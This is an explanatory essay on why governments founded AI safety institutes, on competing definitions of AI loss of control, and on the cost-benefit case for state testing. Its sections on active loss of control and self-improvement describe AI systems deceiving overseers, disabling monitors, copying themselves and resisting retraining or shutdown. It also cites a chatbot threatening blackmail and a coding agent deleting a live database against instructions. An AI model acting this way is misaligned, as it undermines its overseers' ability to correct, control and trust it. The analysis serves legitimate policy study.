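# Loss of control of AI as a reason for government AI safety institutes

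## What government AI safety institutes are and why the first was founded

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks for a government, usually without the power to regulate. Britain founded the first in November 2023. The United States announced a counterpart the same week, and a year later ten such bodies belonged to an international network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

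The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out three jobs for the UK institute: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making them safe, and to share what it learns with policymakers, companies, other governments and the public. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' agreement.

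### What the institutes test

The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then trains it further on smaller, curated material so that it behaves as the company and its users expect. No one writes instructions for each behaviour, as a programmer would for ordinary software. *Frontier AI*, a UK Government discussion paper of October 2023, describes the resulting model as a black box even to its makers, because it consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that do not map cleanly onto concepts a person could follow.

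Nobody can work out a model's abilities just by reading its code, so people have to test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and, looking back on that year, described several methods. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model's abilities by testing it on hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length through realistic scenarios. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, representative users such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI model, and researchers measure whether it helps them.

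Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix or withhold it. The institutes also test models after release, because users often discover abilities that earlier tests missed, and a released model can easily gain new ones through better prompts, a little extra training or added software.

Added software can also turn a model into an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. A model on its own answers a request with text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program called a scaffold, which prompts it to plan and then carry out each step with tools such as a web browser. In late 2023 the best-known example was AutoGPT, and the British government judged that agents of that generation failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops. Testers were still interested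 in them because a system that acts unsupervised can cause harm without anyone asking it to, whereas in misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm.

"Frontier" is an awkward basis for a public remit because the frontier moves. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models outside regulation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). He was responding to an industry group whose definition covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. The British government wrote "match or exceed", which includes the current leading models but still excludes less capable ones that millions of people may be using.

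### From public warnings to a state tester

Two public warnings about AI came in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether all jobs should be automated, and whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The signatories of the second warning, a single sentence published on 30 May, held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI deserved the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among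 the statement's signatories the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The British government's own project began with the Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* on 24 April. Ministers funded it to build "sovereign" national capability and to spread reliable AI through the economy and public services. They wanted the systems to be safe mainly so that businesses and the public would trust and adopt them, and the announcement did not mention loss of control.

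On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In June the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce, which was to make safety research a key focus before a summit planned for the autumn. The companies promised early or priority access to their models, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

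By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wrote in his first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), that when he arrived in June, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". His examples of rising danger were cyberattacks and biological threats, but he also chose partners who worked on other risks. They included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders came to develop evaluations of social effects.

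Sunak first announced the institute in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He began with the dangers of chemical and biological weapons and terrorism, then turned to cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said last that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the extinction statement, then said that this risk was nothing to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very grave if it did happen, and because many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it.

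He gave separate reasons for a public tester: only the companies were testing their models, they did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He declined to legislate yet, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood, and wanted the institute to develop that understanding first.

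### The three groups of risk

On the day of the speech, the UK Government published its discussion paper, which it said was not official policy. The government grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

The societal harms include the spread of realistic but false content, chatbots that suggest toxic substances as medicine, labour market disruption, and biases that models absorb from their training text and may carry into hiring, lending and healthcare. Misuse includes help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The government said frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, although experts disagreed about how much it added to biological risk.

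The government was much more hedged about loss of control, calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems were cheaper or better, until taking them back became very hard. Or AI systems might act to gain influence and reduce human control, though they would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The government saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as keeping up a lie in simple deception games, but none sufficient to pose a significant risk.

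The groups overlap. False information counts as a societal harm if a chatbot produces it by accident and as misuse if a propagandist requests it. The government also noted that discrimination by a biased model can be seen as an alignment problem, since the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend. The paper also lists misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, as one way humans could lose control. The government placed the worry that people would lose trust in AI, and so permanently forgo its benefits, above all three headings. This worry was closer to the Taskforce's original brief.

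### Bletchley Park and the launch

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its agenda covered fewer risks than the discussion paper. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to international and domestic processes already under way. It added that this was not meant to minimise those harms.

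Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible sources, but did not estimate how likely either was. The declaration is broader than the summit's agenda because it also covers fairness, privacy and bias, which they called "critically important". On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, joined ten AI companies in a statement on safety testing, set out in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

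That same day the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained chair. The government promised to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

At almost the same time, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of the agency's response to a recent executive order on AI. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported that Raimondo spoke of evaluating "known and emerging risks" of frontier models. The planned work also included authenticating AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce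 to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

### What the launch wording promised

The UK Government promised in its press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would test new frontier AI before and after release, "exploring all the risks". At one end of the range it put social harms, with bias and misinformation as its examples. At the other it put "the most unlikely but extreme risk", which it illustrated with a total loss of human control over AI.

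The wording commits the government to exploring both ends of the range, so an institute that never looked at bias would fall short of the promise, and so would one that treated loss of control as science fiction. It also shows that ministers thought the extreme end improbable, though how improbable is hard to tell. "Most unlikely" can mean the least likely item on the list or simply very unlikely, and neither Sunak nor his officials gave a figure. Ministers promised here to explore the risks, which means studying them, but not to prevent them.

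Across the range from bias to loss of control, the risks become more severe but less likely. A government could reasonably put most of its effort at either end, depending on whether it considers severity or likelihood more important, and the press release gives no basis for choosing between them.

The longer policy paper does not settle the question either. In it, the UK Government numbered four areas for early evaluations: capabilities useful to malicious actors, societal impacts, the strength of existing safeguards, and loss of control. On loss of control, the government wrote that there "may be a risk", but it listed specific abilities to test for, such as whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate itself, adapt to human attempts to intervene, or help create more powerful AI. There is little basis for reading the numbering as a ranking. The government attached no budgets or staff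 numbers to the four areas and expected the list to grow.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, came closest to explaining why the disputed risk of loss of control was included. In her foreword she conceded that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising", and she wanted the institute to move the discussion from the speculative towards the empirical. On that view, a minister could fund tests for loss of control without believing in the risk. The institute's stated mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI, does not depend on that belief either.

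Much of Sunak's case for state testing would hold even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI. Companies should not be left to judge their own models on bias or bioweapons, and only the state has the secret information needed to assess some national security threats. But in April 2023 the same government was funding a taskforce to speed up AI adoption, and by November it had a permanent body for safety testing. The most prominent warnings between those dates were about extinction. This sequence does not prove that the warnings caused the change, but it makes it hard to dismiss the most extreme risks as incidental to the decision.

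## What losing control of AI means

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and there is no clear way to regain it. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. A control incident, by contrast, is a limited, recoverable case of an AI system acting outside the bounds its operators set.

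Many writers use "loss of control" for both minor events and serious danger, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked for a settled definition and found none. They feared that policymakers would raise false alarms over minor events and that the serious danger would then seem remote. Definitions from other industries were little help, since the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path in aviation, or that someone has lost a radioactive source in the nuclear sector.

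### Four definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases in which people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The new wording includes those cases. Because the systems must be outside "anyone's" control, the definition does not apply if a thief or a hostile government can still direct them.

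The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its definition of loss of control is much broader, covering the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's list of possible sources, which includes misalignment, deception, self-replication and self-improvement. The code does not require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues argue that it may already cover an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, because the user could not reliably direct it to do the task. Other provisions narrow the code somewhat by limiting it to risks that are specific to the most capable models and significantly affect the EU market.

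California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the idea twice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where the model does one of several listed things, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers also have 15 days to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury could trigger this duty, but the legislature did not define "loss of control" in that provision, so it is unclear what kind of event would have to cause the injury.

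*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a report for RAND, an American research institute. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. The definition does not require the loss to be permanent, and much of the report's advice is about containing it.

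| Definition | Must the operator be unwilling? | Must the system act autonomously? | How much harm? | Must recovery be extremely costly or impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, but nobody at all may have control | In the scenarios it examines, yes | No threshold | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No, only the ability to control matters | No | No figure, but a significant effect on the EU market | No |
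| SB 53 | Yes, by implication ("evading") | Yes, by implication | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion; one injury for an incident report | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Yes, by implication (oversight "fails") | Yes | Potentially catastrophic | No |

The least obvious of these conditions is that the operator is unwilling. Someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this possibility. That person would be willing at the start, but control would still be lost once nobody, including them, could stop the system.

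Some definitions are looser than any in the table. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concedes that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read strictly, that definition would mean developers have never fully controlled large language models.

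### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Misuse is not loss of control, because the person doing the harm is still directing the system. The remedies for misuse are the usual ones against criminals and hostile states, along with safeguards that make a model refuse to help them.

An ordinary malfunction is a failure the operator can stop and repair. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The damage was real, but regaining control of the system was easy.

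Misalignment can cause loss of control, but the two are different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an early version of a leading chatbot misaligned because it told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, which nobody had intended. The report distinguishes such behaviour from loss of control. A badly misaligned system is still under control if it runs on an isolated computer that people can switch off.

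Control can also fail without misalignment. Stix and colleagues expect that "pure malfunctions" would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, and that one could be disastrous in a system with enough access to critical infrastructure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. A government that funded only alignment research would therefore leave part of the danger unaddressed.

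### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system resists or evades the people overseeing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for this. The system needs sufficient abilities, such as deceiving people, planning over long periods and copying itself to other computers. It also needs a tendency to use them against human control, and people have to deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity to do so. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

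In passive loss of control, people stop exercising appropriate oversight of an AI system, according to the House of Lords Library. They might trust the system's decisions too much, or fear falling behind competitors who check less. The system doesn't have to resist control for this to happen, and it could be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.

An institute can test for active loss of control before a model's release by giving the model a chance to deceive its overseers or disable a monitor and observing whether it does. These tests would not show whether a hospital or an army will still have staff who can work without the model in five years. To find that out, someone would have to examine the organisation.

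Researchers have focused on active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers passive scenarios only in a footnote and part of a chapter on human autonomy, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examines only systems that seek power.

### Sudden and gradual loss

The best-known scenarios are sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls them "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a vastly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off, and uses their bodies as material. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals make some of the same steps useful,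 such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI systems cause a series of smaller disruptions, such as floods of false information, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Each disruption weakens political institutions, markets or public trust and makes the others harder to deal with. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, social harms contribute to catastrophe, so an institute that studied only spectacular dangers would ignore some of its causes. The accumulative hypothesis covers more than loss of control, because a society could collapse this way even if every AI system in it had obeyed its operators.

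*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no sudden final event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because many other people find it worthwhile to supply it, and because the buyer can earn money by doing something useful.

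If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, people's influence over companies and governments weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and consumers lose influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want. Voters could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing people could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, making further losses of influence harder to prevent.

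In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many people cannot meet basic needs. Economic output might grow rapidly in either case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

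The argument depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, pointing out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If people remained necessary for a substantial part of the economy, they would keep some of the leverage they are predicted to lose. Pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies without working, which suggests that votes can protect people who produce little. But pensioners live in countries where most other adults work and pay taxes, so nobody knows how well votes would protect people if most adults didn't.

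A gradual loss of control leaves more time to respond, but it may go unnoticed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there might be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their capacity to shape the future. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking how many humans remain in the groups whose agreement decides an outcome. They also recommend assessing whether organisations could restore human decision-making if necessary.

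### How self-improvement could lead to loss of control

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. A company that can still inspect, stop and roll back a rapidly improving system has control of it, so recursive self-improvement is not in itself loss of control.

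The process starts when a developer's AI systems write code and run experiments that produce a system better at this work, so the next one arrives sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose that the first new generation takes 12 months and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, the following generations take six months, three months and so on, and even an endless series would take 24 months in total. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the series takes 48 months. If each takes twice as much, every generation takes 12 months and progress does not accelerate. Real research would hit limits long before the series ended, because experiments take time and need computer chips.

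When AI development speeds up, people do not get faster at checking the results. If a new generation of AI arrives every few weeks instead of every year, they no longer have months to test each one. They must either hold up the research or let AI systems do most of the checking, and a company in a race has a strong reason not to hold it up. Once AI systems do most of the checking, passive loss of control has begun inside the company.

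An undetected flaw can spread when AI systems help to build their successors. Suppose one generation has an aim that its developers did not intend and their tests did not catch, and it helps to train the next generation and write its tests. The successor may inherit the aim and be better at concealing it. If instrumental convergence holds, the successor will also have a reason to avoid correction, because it cannot pursue its aim if people retrain it or switch it off. Once a later generation can evade its overseers or copy itself elsewhere, the loss of control can become active.

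By then recovery would be very hard. The people attempting it would face systems more capable than any they had properly tested, and might be relying on advice from other systems with the same flaw.

This sequence could stop at any step. Improvements might become too hard to find, testers might detect the unintended aim, or managers might insist on a pause between generations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that automating AI research can accelerate loss of control scenarios, not that it must lead to them. The practical problem for an institute is that a careful test of one generation goes out of date sooner when the next arrives faster.

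### Control incidents and permanent loss

Stix and colleagues sort events by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They draw the line between deviations and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which is a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

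A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The review used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of its chart show the same measurement. That hides cases in which severity and persistence differ, such as a very expensive failure that ends in an hour. The chart also leaves out gradual disempowerment as too uncertain to include.

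*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its advice on the difference between losses of control from which recovery is "extremely costly" and those from which it is "impossible". It notes that an irrecoverable loss could leave humanity alive but marginalised indefinitely, rather than extinct. Emergency plans can help while recovery is still possible, but only prevention can protect against an irrecoverable loss.

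The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers governments a scale of warning levels. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people are using. The Institute's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* separates level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse what has happened. The scale lets a government take small incidents seriously without treating each one as a catastrophe. A behaviour does not have to pass through every level in order, and a system that is good at hiding might show nothing until level 4.

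### Five test cases

These five cases are invented. They show how much an institute's workload would depend on its choice of definition.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Somani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside computer system during a test, and the testers stop it | No | Yes, read literally | Only if someone is hurt, or possibly if it deceived its developer | Arguably |
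| Trading programs crash a market for minutes | No | No, unless they run on general-purpose AI | No, unless they run on a frontier model | No, unless they run on general-purpose AI |
| A ministry can no longer work without an AI it does not understand | Only if the supplier has lost control too | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Criminals run a stolen model | No | No, if the criminals can direct it | Not as loss of control | No |
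| A chatbot encourages self-harm | No | Yes, read literally | Unclear if the user comes to harm | No |

The case of the agent in the outside system, which has real counterparts from 2026, is a control incident. The strictest definition excludes it because the testers easily regained control. SB 53 separately requires developers to report, even without an injury, when a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That duty does not apply inside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, so whether the incident must be reported could depend on the purpose of the test. An institute that recorded only events meeting the strictest definition would have nothing to record until it was too late. It needs to collect control incidents as evidence about the larger risk, while classifying them separately from loss of control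 in the strictest sense.

**The market crash** could easily be the most expensive of the five, but it may not be loss of control under any of the definitions. Ordinary trading programs are not general-purpose AI, and each one may have followed its instructions exactly, with the crash caused by how they reacted to one another. The exchange can halt trading, and the owners can switch the programs off. Financial regulators already have the expertise for this, so an AI safety institute would add little unless traders began to hand decisions to general-purpose agents. The institute could then test how large numbers of copies of the same model behave together, which a test of a single copy would not reveal.

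**The dependent ministry.** Officials could switch the AI system off, but the ministry would stop working too. If the supplier can still change or withdraw the system, it is not outside "anyone's" control, even though the elected government has lost much of its own. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as a typical step towards disempowerment. SB 53 does not cover it, because no model has evaded control and there is no single incident to report. Testing the model before release would not help much. It would be better to test whether the ministry can run without the system for a week, which follows from Moon and Boudreaux's advice about restoring human decisions. Few institutes could order a ministry to do that, so another part of government would have to.

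If criminals steal a model, the developer loses control of it but the criminals gain control, so this is misuse. SB 53 handles it separately, as unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and requires a report if death or bodily injury results. Definitions that mention only the developer's control can blur the difference between the two problems, which need very different responses. Better security and police work would help against thieves, but would not make a model less likely to resist its own developer. An institute might reasonably test for both, with different specialists. The case would change if the criminals ran the model as an agent and then could not stop it either.

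**The chatbot.** The developer presumably trained the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, so in a literal sense it failed to direct the model reliably. The user might be injured or die, and because SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", a lawyer could argue that the developer had to report the incident. Yet the developer can withdraw or retrain the chatbot the same day. The harm may be grave, but it belongs with the near-term social harms that institutes also have reason to study. If an institute counted it as loss of control, it would have to count almost every unwanted output too, and ministers could no longer tell from the number of cases whether AI systems were becoming harder to control or just more widely used.

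## The argument from loss of control to state testing

British ministers never set out step by step how the danger of losing control of AI leads to a publicly funded testing body. But Sunak's speech and the launch documents contain the parts of an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems could escape human control.
2. Losing control would be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
3. The probability of losing control is not negligible.
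4. AI developers, left to themselves, will test for the danger too little.
5. A public body can find warning signs in time for someone to act on them.

If all five hold, the state has a good reason to fund such a body.

Whether AI systems could escape control, how much developers test, and whether a public body's warnings come in time are empirical questions. Tests and incidents already bear on the first. The other two premises mix facts with values. Evidence could show how many people a loss of control would kill, but not whether it would be a catastrophe for people to live comfortably with no say over their future. Whether a probability is negligible depends on what is at stake. Most travellers accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that the airline will lose their luggage, but few would board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

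The argument can survive the failure of some premises but not others. If AI systems could never escape control, it would fail, although governments could still test for misuse. If people could always regain control eventually, the argument would be weaker but would survive, because a disaster can kill many people before anyone stops it. If developers already tested enough, the danger would be unchanged, but taxpayers would have less reason to pay for more tests. Someone who expects tests to miss the warning signs could accept the other four premises and still reject the institute in favor of a moratorium like the one proposed in the 2023 pause letter.

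### How bad losing control would be

Societies usually learn to handle a dangerous technology from its accidents. When a plane crashes, for example, investigators study the crash and the manufacturer changes the design. Nobody could do that after human extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of AI might understand their mistake but be unable to correct it. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) says that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

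However, the second premise is stronger than necessary. Only four of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found ended in extinction. If a third of losses of control killed everyone and the rest did little damage, preventing one would still be enormously valuable, on average a third as valuable as if they all killed everyone.

People may also give too little attention to a danger of this kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes several reasons: people struggle to estimate the probability of unprecedented events, policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and extinction risks are market failures because someone who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit. The last reason applies equally to AI companies.

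Some philosophers would also count the value of everyone who might live in the future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in today's decisions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy. But they think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already apply to roads, supports spending more on preventing catastrophes.

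### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government spends £100 million a year on an institute in a country of 69 million people, roughly the population of Britain. British officials put a money value on preventing a road death, counting lost output, medical costs and grief. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives this value as £2,411,659, in 2023 prices despite the title.

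At that value, saving all 69 million people in the country from certain death would be worth about £166 trillion (69 million times £2,411,659). The institute's £100 million budget therefore breaks even if the institute cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by about 1 in 1.7 million (£100 million divided by £166 trillion). With a rounder value of £2 million per death, the figure is 1 in 1.4 million. Both are small changes in risk. The budget would also break even if the institute prevented about 41 ordinary deaths a year.

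The reduction depends on how large the risk was to begin with and how much of it the institute removes.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Share of that risk the institute must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 60% |
| 1 in 10 million | More than all of it |

The calculation leaves out everyone who lives abroad. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so counting foreign lives equally would make the institute look more than 100 times as valuable. But the calculation also assumes that everyone dies. If a catastrophe killed one person in ten, the institute would have to reduce the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 170,000.

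### Why the calculation proves too much

Economists who have made similar calculations for AI arrive at far larger budgets. In the United States, officials value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons that avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In Britain, 1% of output is about £30 billion, or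 300 times the budget in the example.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk, a figure it uses to represent the bottom of AI experts' estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, the planner would develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%.

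The same method can produce a case against almost anything. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It values each life at $5 million, or about $34 quadrillion for everyone on Earth in 2009. Removing even a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction would then be worth $34 million. The legal scholar Richard Posner had used a lower value of life for very improbable deaths, which makes such totals less extreme. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment on the grounds that a life is not worth less when the threat to it is less likely.

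Such a calculation can justify almost any amount of spending if someone imagines a large enough harm, because the larger the harm, the smaller the reduction in probability needed to make the spending worthwhile. Nobody could observe whether an institute had cut a yearly risk by 1 in 1.7 million. An institute could also increase the risk by the same amount, for example if a company released a dangerous model sooner because government testers had found nothing wrong with it. That would do as much harm as the break-even reduction does good, and nobody could observe it either. A government that funded every programme that passed this test, such as those against asteroids, engineered viruses and supervolcanoes, would soon run out of money.

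The calculation still shows that anyone who rejects the institute on cost alone must think either that the yearly risk is well below one in a million or that the institute removes almost none of it. Deciding whether either view is right requires independent evidence about the risk.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high numbers.

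AI Impacts asked a different 661 researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction through AI in general. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises that four versions of the question got similar answers and calls the result robust. The answers were fairly stable, but that does not show they were accurate, even with thousands of respondents.

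The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions, in a months-long tournament in 2022. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

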